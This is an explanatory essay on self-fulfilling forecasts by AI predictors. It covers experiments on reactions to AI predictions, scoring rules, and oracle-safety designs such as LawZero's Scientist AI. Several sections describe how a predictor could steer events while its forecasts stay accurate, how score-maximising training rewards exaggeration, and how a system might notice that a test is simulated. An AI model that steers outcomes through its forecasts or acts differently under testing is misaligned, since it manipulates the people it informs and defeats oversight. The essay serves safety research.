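In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (2024), Gorny, Groos and Strobel showed people a prediction of their choice before they made it, which is closer to announcing a forecast. In the study, 754 people each decided how much of 200 points, worth £2, to give to a stranger. An AI trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as age and education to predict whether each participant would give 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. In testing, it was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guesses.

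On average, seeing a prediction had no detectable effect on whether people's choices fell within the predicted range, although fewer should have done so if people like to prove predictions wrong. But people who received a prediction directly from the AI gave 31.5% of their points, compared with 35.8% for people who received no prediction. A forecast that covers a wide range can change people's decisions without becoming less accurate. For example, if someone would have given 100 points but gave 60 after seeing a prediction of 51 to 100, the prediction was still right.

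It's not clear that the predictions caused the drop. A third group learned that an expert had tested the AI and decided whether they should see its prediction. People whose expert decided against showing it gave the least, about 29%, though they never saw a prediction. The difference between them and people whose expert approved could be due to chance. Perhaps some people gave less simply because an AI, or an expert, had been judging them.

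Gorny and colleagues found defiance among people who scored above average on a questionnaire about disliking threats to their freedom. Those who received a prediction gave amounts that averaged about 3.8 percentage points further below the predicted range than similar people who hadn't received one. The researchers also cite a 1975 experiment in which Hannah and others told people that a personality test had predicted their choices between pairs of designs. People went against the predictions more often when told the test had medium or high accuracy than when told its accuracy was low. If the same holds for AI, a better reputation for accuracy could make some people less likely to do what it predicts.

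Both experiments test how people react to predictions about themselves. Bank runs and marches depend on whether people believe predictions about everyone else, and nobody feels a need to defy those to prove that she is free. Trust in such predictions could be higher or lower, and these experiments don't measure it.

Trust also depends on the question. Alexander expects people to accept precise probabilities more readily from an AI than from a person, partly because science fiction portrays machines as thinking that way. But he discounted the forecasts he got about a US–China treaty to slow AI development, which his own movement is spending heavily to bring about. FutureSearch's system gave the treaty a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He decided that these systems aren't good at this kind of question and stayed hopeful. If every campaigner had believed the forecasts and given up, the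 treaty would presumably have become even less likely.

### How near AI forecasters are to having a choice

No one has directly measured any of the quantities in the reach and credibility model for an AI forecast of a public event. The box experiment allows a rough guess at credibility, c. If someone thinks an AI is right 62.5% of the time about a choice with two equally likely options, its prediction should move her from 50% to 62.5%. That is a quarter of the way to certainty, so c is about 0.25. Even if the whole town heard the AI's forecast, its reach times credibility, rc, would be at most 0.25. That is too low for the AI to have more than one accurate forecast of the march to choose from, or for its forecast to start or stop the run on Diamond's bank.

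The guess could easily be too low for a system with a well-known track record, since the players had no record to judge by, and far too high for questions on which people hold strong views, such as the treaty.

Even when rc is low, more than one forecast can be accurate if people's thresholds are close enough together. Suppose r is 0.1 and c is 0.25, so rc is 0.025. Several forecasts could then be accurate only if the steepest slope of H was above 40. If H is S-shaped, about 80% of people's thresholds would have to lie within three percentage points of each other. This is hard to imagine in a town, though traders who all plan to sell at nearly the same price might come close. Even then, the accurate forecasts would be at most 10 percentage points apart, unless people who missed the forecast copied people who heard it.

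Nobody seems to have shown that any of several different forecasts by an AI forecaster would have proved accurate on a real question. Ordinary use can't settle this, as the forecasts of respiratory infections illustrate. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, partly because it judged that the project's budget was probably far too small. A trusted forecast of 30% might attract more donors, and a forecast of 7% might put them off. But Alexander asked each forecaster for one number, so we can't tell from the answers whether a different number would also have come true. More money might not overcome the biology in any case.

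To show that a forecaster can choose among several accurate forecasts, researchers would have to give comparable groups different forecasts of the same kind of event and find that each came true. The search-engine experiment did something like this with the first three results, but a ranking is only loosely a forecast. The five-round box game is another partial test. One group faced an AI that always predicted "only B" and the other faced an AI that never did. The share of people who took only B ended at roughly 49% in the first group and 31% in the second, so neither forecast was accurate for its group as a whole. The forecasts were as far apart as they could be, but the shares differed by about 18 points. On average, behaviour moved less than a fifth as much as the forecast. It would have to move more than the forecast for there to be a choice of accurate forecasts.

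## What it means for safety when accuracy leaves a choice

Some AI safety researchers want to build powerful oracles, which would only answer questions and leave people to decide what to do. They hope that a system with no goals of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone or seize control. A range of self-fulfilling forecasts complicates this plan, because the system can help determine what happens just by answering a question.

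### How a predictor might come to steer

A 2019 post on an AI safety forum illustrated the worry with an AI laboratory that trains a model to forecast what a camera in its office will record. The staff consult the forecasts before making decisions, so a very good model would have to take its own influence into account. Two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Either forecast would be accurate, and the post argued that the model would give whichever one led to the more predictable future.

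The author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the model currently gives the denunciation forecast 70% of the time and the support forecast 30% of the time. The events it learns from then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, and training pushes it to match them. Training doesn't push it towards the support forecast, even if that future is easier to predict. The proportions might still drift towards whatever is simpler for the model to learn, but that would result from a bias in learning rather than from the model planning ahead.

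The worry combines three claims that need separate evidence: the choice between accurate forecasts has large effects, something inside the system makes that choice, and it does so in pursuit of a goal. A wider range of accurate forecasts supports only the first claim, and only if the forecasts lie far apart, unlike those for the ten cafés. The starting point of training may be enough to determine which forecast the system gives, as it can be for a plain learning algorithm. For the system to pursue a goal, its training must also have favoured some outcomes over others, which an ordinary accuracy score can do.

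### What an accuracy score rewards

If a forecaster announces p and the real probability of the event is q, her expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how inaccurate she is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. She can reduce the second part only if her forecast affects q.

Suppose we grade the march forecaster with r = c = 0.9 on whether one resident, picked at random, turns up. An accurate forecast of 50% has an expected squared error of 0.25, while accurate forecasts of 7% and 93% both have about 0.06. A system that maximises its score would therefore avoid 50% but have no reason to prefer 7% or 93% over the other. It could do slightly better still by announcing an inaccurate 99%, which brings a turnout of 94% and an expected error of 0.060, compared with 0.063 for the accurate 93%. If we graded the forecaster on the turnout itself, all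 three accurate forecasts would have an error of zero, so the incentive depends on how we word the question.

For squared error, the best-scoring forecast satisfies a simple equation unless it is 0 or 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½).

Its inaccuracy equals the slope of the reaction function at that point times the forecast's distance from 50%. The table applies this to the march, and the grading is again on a random resident.

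| Reach r | Credibility c | Accurate forecasts | Best-scoring forecast | Turnout that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% or 84% | 29% or 71% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 26%, 50%, 74% | 9% or 91% | 19% or 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 7%, 50%, 93% | 1% or 99% | 6% or 94% |

In this town, a score-maximising system starts to exaggerate once rc passes 0.2, half the level at which a second accurate forecast becomes possible. Such a system can therefore be unsafe even when only one forecast would prove accurate. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.5, for example, it would announce 84%, which is 13 points too high.

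Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if we draw smooth reaction functions at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it is exactly 0 or 1. For squared error and two outcomes, they showed that the forecast's error is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function, so a maximum slope of 0.2 limits the error to 10 percentage points.

In the simulations with straight-line reactions, the largest errors matched this limit up to a slope of 0.5, where they reached 25 points. At steeper slopes they shrank, falling to 10 points at 0.8, because a forecast can't go below 0% or above 100% and the outcome follows it more closely. But a forecast with a small error can still change the outcome a lot. If the accurate forecast is 50% and the slope is 0.8, the best score comes from announcing 0% or 100%. Announcing 100% makes the real probability 90%, so the forecast is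 10 points off but has raised the probability by 40 points.

They also simulated questions with five possible answers, using 948 randomly generated reactions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities averaged 0.10. A forecast that far off could overstate one answer by 7 percentage points and understate another by 7.

### Changing the score

Some proper scoring rules explicitly reward one outcome. An example is the squared-error rule with one point added whenever the event happens. A forecaster who can't affect the event can't affect the bonus either, so an honest forecast still gets the best expected score. In the startup example, though, the system would score much higher with an accurate forecast of 0.9 than with an accurate forecast of 0.1. If the bonus were given for failure instead, the system would score higher with 0.1.

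No strictly proper scoring rule can make a system indifferent between three accurate forecasts of a yes-or-no event. The expected score of an accurate forecast, plotted against the forecast, is a curve that bends upwards everywhere, so it can have the same height at no more than two points. This shape also means that the highest or lowest accurate forecast always gets the best expected score.

Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that keep the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event as close to accurate as we like, provided we know a limit on how steeply people react. But they proved that under every such rule, the penalty for the same mistake varies enormously with the forecast. A human expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for one near 50%. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. With three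 or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as we like.

Another approach is to score two predictors against each other, so that each receives the other's squared error minus its own. The event's uncertainty, q(1 − q) where q is its real probability, adds equally to both errors and cancels out, so neither predictor gains by making the event more predictable. In the earlier example, where announcing p makes the real probability 0.3 + 0.5p, a single predictor scores best by announcing 100%. Suppose instead that two predictors have equal influence and both announce the accurate 60%. If one switches to 70%, the real probability becomes 62.5%, and the one that switched loses because it is off by 7.5 points and the other by only 2.5. Hudson's joint scoring rules use this kind of contest for predictors that advise a decision-maker. But two predictors that give the same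 accurate forecast tie whichever forecast it is, so the contest alone may not determine which one they give.

### Training a system to ignore its own effects

A system could also learn to match its forecast to the outcome while treating the outcome as fixed. Treutlein and Hudson show in a post that this kind of training can settle only on accurate forecasts. It works like the repeated correction of the march forecasts and doesn't test whether a different forecast would have made turnout more predictable.

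Such a system can therefore end up with a poor score. Suppose forecasts of 40% and 95% are both accurate and stable, while a forecast of 70% is accurate but unstable. A system that starts at 60% and corrects its errors settles at 40%, where its expected squared error is 0.24. At 95% it would have been 0.05. Although the system hasn't steered towards predictability, it has still brought about one outcome when another was possible, and its starting point determined which.

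The incentive to steer events can come back unnoticed. Treutlein and Hudson mention this risk in methods that try many forecasts and learn which ones score best, since a forecast can score well by changing the event. A search over training settings can have the same effect if it keeps the settings with the lowest total error, because systems that steer may have lower errors. A company that launched several versions of a forecaster and kept the one with the best public record would presumably run the same risk, even if each version's training was harmless.

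In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. They consider this ideal for safety, but think it is unlikely to arise by default and don't know how to train for it. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the result, so an oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could fit the data equally well and differ only once people use them.

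Even a blind oracle might find a self-fulfilling forecast by accident. If it predicts the real world, that world contains a system just like itself, and predicting that system's forecast leads back to the same set of accurate answers. Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing the system in the predicted world with a much simpler oracle that gives a fixed answer. This leaves only one prediction, but in the march with r = c = 0.9 it can be inaccurate. If the simple oracle always announces 60%, the real one predicts the turnout that would follow, 69%, and publishing that forecast leads to a turnout of 81%. If the simple oracle always announces 40%, the real one publishes 31% and turnout is 19%. Whoever sets the simple oracle's answer therefore has a large influence on the size of the march.

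### LawZero's design

LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the main safety requirement with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict Brazil's World Cup result. He could make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. To avoid creating that incentive, LawZero requires that nothing in the Predictor's training depend on the consequences of its answers.

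*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to every stage of training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. Developers may not reward it for the effects of its forecasts or choose between saved versions by their performance after release. They may use records of what happened after a forecast only as ordinary data for a new training run.

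One of their examples shows how much an accurate Predictor could do without this rule. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor that wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. The number would reach 10 after about 20 steps on average and then stay close to it. Anyone who checked the forecasts would find them perfectly calibrated.

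Bengio and colleagues define a symmetry that a disinterested predictor should have. In this example, its pushes on the number at 5 and at −5 must be equally strong and in opposite directions. This excludes a predictor aiming for 10, which would push upwards in both places. They acknowledge that it still allows a predictor aiming for zero, which would push down at 5 and up at −5. Because ordinary errors can break the symmetry in a partly trained Predictor, they require it only of the training process.

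Bengio and colleagues' main safety theorem limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor to the product of two numbers. The first is the share of Predictors that are dangerous before training favours any of them, taken at the level of training error where that share is largest. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. For example, if the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured either.

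### Whether disinterest settles the answer

Removing the incentive to steer doesn't determine which accurate forecast people hear. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose training the system on questions of the form "what would the probability be if you answered q?" for many values of q. Each has one right answer, f(q). A Predictor that answered them all well would learn the whole reaction function without choosing a point on it. Fornasiere and colleagues say making such answers accurate is an unsolved problem. Only the forecast the system announces can be compared with an outcome, so the other answers are hard to check.

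When more than one forecast would be accurate, somebody or something must decide which to publish. In the LawZero design, the *Scaffold* decides. It is ordinary software around the Predictor that follows written rules outsiders can audit. Bengio and colleagues require a published forecast to satisfy f(p) = p, as the Predictor estimates it. If no forecast does, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

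The Scaffold also includes a safety check, the *Guardrail*, which estimates the chance of a specified harm if the system releases the forecast and the chance if it releases nothing. If the difference is too large, the system declines to answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the Guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing that number will cause harm, so the system withholds it. The Guardrail compares the two chances of harm in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so the check is sensitive to small increases in the chance of rare disasters.

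In the newspaper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate. Suppose the specified harm is a run, and its chance without a forecast is 10%. Releasing the 90% forecast would multiply the odds of a run by 81, so the Guardrail should block it. Now suppose depositors are already frightened, and the chance without a forecast is 90%. The 90% forecast adds no harm, so it passes the check, even though a 10% forecast would have been just as accurate and would probably have saved the bank. The Guardrail compares a forecast with the no-forecast baseline, so it can stop a predictor from making things worse but can't make it give the most helpful forecast.

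Declining to answer could also cause harm. If a trusted service that normally rates every bank refused to rate one, depositors might take the refusal as a warning. The Guardrail would need to compare the effects of a forecast with what people would do after a visible refusal, which may differ from what they would do if nobody had asked.

Bengio and colleagues also let the Scaffold choose the safer of several accurate forecasts. Under that rule, the frightened depositors would get the 10% forecast. The rule gives no guidance when people disagree about which outcome is better, as they might about a political march whose turnout could be 7% or 93%.

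Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing whichever forecast "commits the least about the future". If that means the one closest to even odds, this rule would select 50% for the march and 0.8 for the startup. Both are unstable, so the system would probably drift away from them if people kept asking.

### Reporting a range

Asking a predictor what would happen if nobody read its answer would usually leave it only one accurate forecast. Heitzig objects that this forecast describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read it. In the traffic example, the forecast might be a 90% chance of a clear road, and publishing it would cut the real chance to 18%.

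He proposes instead that the oracle report a set of probabilities, usually an interval, chosen by a fixed rule. The set must remain right after people have read it, even if they take only part of it seriously. If the oracle reports "10% to 40%" and a reader acts as though it had reported "10% to 20%", the resulting probability must still lie between 10% and 40%. The rule also excludes values that no such reading would bring about, except those that fill small gaps and so keep the answer simple. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets these conditions.

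The smallest interval runs from the baseline to the forecast that repeated correction would reach from there, if a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single numbers in it. If the startup's baseline is 40%, the interval is 10% to 40%. Another version of the rule includes every accurate forecast and gives 10% to 90%.

Only the wider rule measures a predictor's range. In the march with r = c = 0.9, the baseline of 50% is an accurate forecast, so the narrower rule gives only 50%, and readers don't learn that 7% and 93% were also possible. The wider rule gives 7% to 93%. For the amateur, both rules give 50%. Publishing the wider interval would let people see the range widen as a service's audience grew.

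Heitzig calls the decision between the two rules a real modelling choice, so people still have some discretion, though they exercise it in advance and in the open. Others could exercise more discretion after publication. If every newspaper shortened "7% to 93%" to "up to 93%", and readers acted on the higher number, the headline writers would have made the choice. The wide interval may also be of little use to the organisers deciding how many stewards to hire.

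### What a trial with few users can't show

The following is an inference from the model, though it fits Hudson and Treutlein's point about historical data. Suppose a company tests two systems on the march, each with a reach of 0.05 and a credibility of 0.9. The first gives accurate forecasts and the second maximises its score. In the trial both announce 50% and turnout is 50%, so the company can't tell them apart by their answers. At a reach of 0.9, the first can still announce 50%, while the second announces 1% or 99%.

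Monitoring the system as its audience grows would help if the company knew what to look for. The score-maximising system starts to exaggerate slightly when its reach passes about 0.22. An honest system gives no such warning. Its only accurate forecast is 50% until its reach passes about 0.44, when other forecasts also become accurate. The trial provides no evidence about which of these it would give, because only one forecast was accurate then. As far as anyone has measured, today's AI forecasters are still in a position like that of the system in the trial.

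A company could test its system on simulated crowds whose reaction functions the company knows. It could describe each crowd to the system, ask for a forecast, and record which of the possible accurate forecasts it gives. If the answers changed with the starting point, the choice would look accidental. If they always led to the more predictable outcome, or to one that benefited the company, that would be evidence of steering. Simulated people may not react like real ones, and a capable system might notice the difference, so finding no evidence of steering would be only moderately reassuring.

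### Who chooses, and whether a true forecast can be wrong

The operator of a trusted predictor could also choose which accurate forecast to publish, though this too is an inference. By asking a Predictor "what would happen if we announced q?" for each possible q, the operator could find every forecast that would come true if announced. An operator who owned shares could publish the accurate forecast that raised their price, and one who disliked the march could publish 7%. Neither would have to lie, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, and each success would add to a record that people take as a sign of skill.

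Written rules for the Scaffold would make this harder if outsiders could confirm that the operator followed them. The operator could also have to record every accurate forecast it found and its reason for choosing one. A regulator could then ask why the operator gave a bank's depositors a forecast of 90% when 10% would also have been accurate.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, the article with the two police captains, argues that it can be a mistake to excuse a forecaster for having been right, as people usually do. A prediction can come true even though the forecaster misunderstood why. When that happens, nobody gets the usual signal to look for an error, and it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for the result.

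When several forecasts would have been accurate, a predictor can also be at fault for which one it chose, and checking the outcome won't reveal this. If a newspaper's AI announces a 90% chance of a bank run and the bank fails, the newspaper can say its forecast was correct, but the depositors can reply that a forecast of 10% would have been correct too. How much blame the newspaper deserves seems to depend on what it knew. A human analyst who expected a run and never considered her influence made an understandable mistake, but a company whose system had worked out both forecasts before publishing one can't use that excuse.

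A forecaster should not necessarily pick the accurate forecast with the best outcome. The choice looks easy for a bank run, which almost nobody wants. But for the march, the forecaster would be deciding how many people protest, while those people believe they are learning what their neighbours had already decided. Hudson and Treutlein raise a related difficulty for AI. An oracle would need a good understanding of what is better for humanity to choose a forecast on that basis. Giving an AI that understanding is the hard problem that people hoped to avoid by building a system that only predicts.
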